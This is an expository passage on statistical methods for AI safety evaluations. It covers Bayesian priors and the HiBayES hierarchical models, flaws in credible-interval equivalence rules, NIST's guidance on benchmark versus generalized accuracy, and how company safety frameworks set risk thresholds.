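A cost-based rule needs the probability that a model is unsafe, which a p-value does not provide. Bayesian methods calculate it by combining the data with a *prior*, which states how probable each possible harm rate was before the test. For the model with 3 harmful answers in 150, if every rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally probable beforehand, there is only about a 7 percent chance that the true rate is below 1 percent. If the prior instead carries as much weight as 200 earlier requests and has an average rate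 of 0.5 percent, perhaps because similar models did well, the chance is about 46 percent. The choice of prior clearly matters, although both results are far below the 95 percent that a cautious developer might want.

AISI researchers built HiBayES (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), Bayesian software for AI evaluations. It uses *hierarchical* models, which account for how questions are grouped into topics and topics into broader domains. The method estimates every level at once and pulls each group's result towards the average of related groups, most strongly where there is little data. This is useful for tests of AI agents, where a single task can cost hundreds of dollars and an evaluator may have fewer than 20 results.

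In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47 percent on 1,257 coding questions and 84 percent on 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average over all the questions is about 78 percent, close to the reasoning score mostly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance is about midway between the two domain scores. The same model could therefore pass a 75 percent threshold on the plain average and fail it on the hierarchical estimate. The right weights depend on what people will use the model for, so neither figure is correct in general.

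Luettgau and colleagues also criticize thresholds that ignore uncertainty. If a developer sets the threshold for concern at 25 percent on a dangerous task, it makes little sense to call a score of 24.9 percent harmless and 25.1 percent risky. A Bayesian estimate is more informative because it gives the probability that the true score is above 25 percent. But a gate still needs a cutoff for that probability, and a model could miss the new cutoff just as narrowly.

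One recommended rule treats two models as equivalent if the narrower of their 95 percent credible intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule shares the main flaw of the ordinary gate, because testing one model less widens its interval and makes the two more likely to count as equivalent. Suppose one model fails 100 of 1,000 prompts and another fails 1 of 10. With a prior that treats all failure rates as equally probable, the intervals are about 8 to 12 percent and 1 to 37 percent. The models count as equivalent even though the second could fail more than three times as often. An equivalence margin avoids this in a Bayesian analysis too, if the evaluator requires a high probability that the difference in failure rates is smaller than the margin.

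Luettgau and colleagues respond to the objection that priors are subjective by arguing that a stated prior is open to criticism, and that treating every score as equally likely is often unreasonable. They recommend priors weak enough for the data to overturn. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 conference paper that uses the same software, reports a practical advantage in a test of AI agents, where the estimated effect of extra reasoning was four times less sensitive to the amount of data than with a bootstrap that resampled whole groups. However, a strong prior also makes estimates stable, so stability doesn't show that they are accurate.

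### NIST's guidance on evaluation statistics

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on a fixed list of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on the wider set of questions that the list represents. NIST's summary, *New Report*, explains that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy also include the uncertainty from choosing the questions. A limit on harm to the public concerns generalized accuracy. Asking a model the same 30 questions ten times each would give 300 results, but these could not support rule B's claim about harmful requests in general.

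Keller and colleagues recommend considering mixed models, which resemble the hierarchical models in HiBayES and can give narrower intervals but require more assumptions. They leave the choice of method to the evaluator. A separate draft on running automated benchmarks was open for comment until March 31, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Smith (2026) writes in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft advises evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to qualify their claims.

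### Thresholds in company frameworks

Most leading developers have published safety frameworks with thresholds for when a model needs stronger safeguards, but they usually define these thresholds in words rather than numbers. Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's cyberattack threshold, which applies when a model gives enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". One of OpenAI's applies when a model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Companies often check such thresholds with private tests, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a model has crossed one. Rules A and B can't be applied until someone turns the words into a number and a test.

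Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit limit gives outsiders a reference point for seeing when a company weakens its standards.

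The best argument for a fixed threshold such as rule B, over a rule that recalculates costs and probabilities for each model, is that anyone can check it from the numbers of trials and harmful answers. A company that misses a published 1 percent limit has to delay the release or change the limit in public, whereas a company with a flexible rule can revise its prior and still say it followed the rule. Anterola and colleagues add that, without a common minimum, a company with weaker thresholds puts pressure on its competitors to match them.

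A fixed threshold can still be badly chosen, and it may become outdated as attackers improve or safeguards change. Developers can get much of the benefit of both approaches if they choose the limit and confidence level by weighing the consequences of wrongly passing or failing a model, publish those choices with their reasons, and then apply the rule mechanically. For severe harms, this would often mean a limit on the failure rate far below 1 percent, which would require more trials without a failure than any benchmark can supply. The developer would then need other evidence, such as attacks by skilled teams, or safeguards that work even if the model is dangerous.
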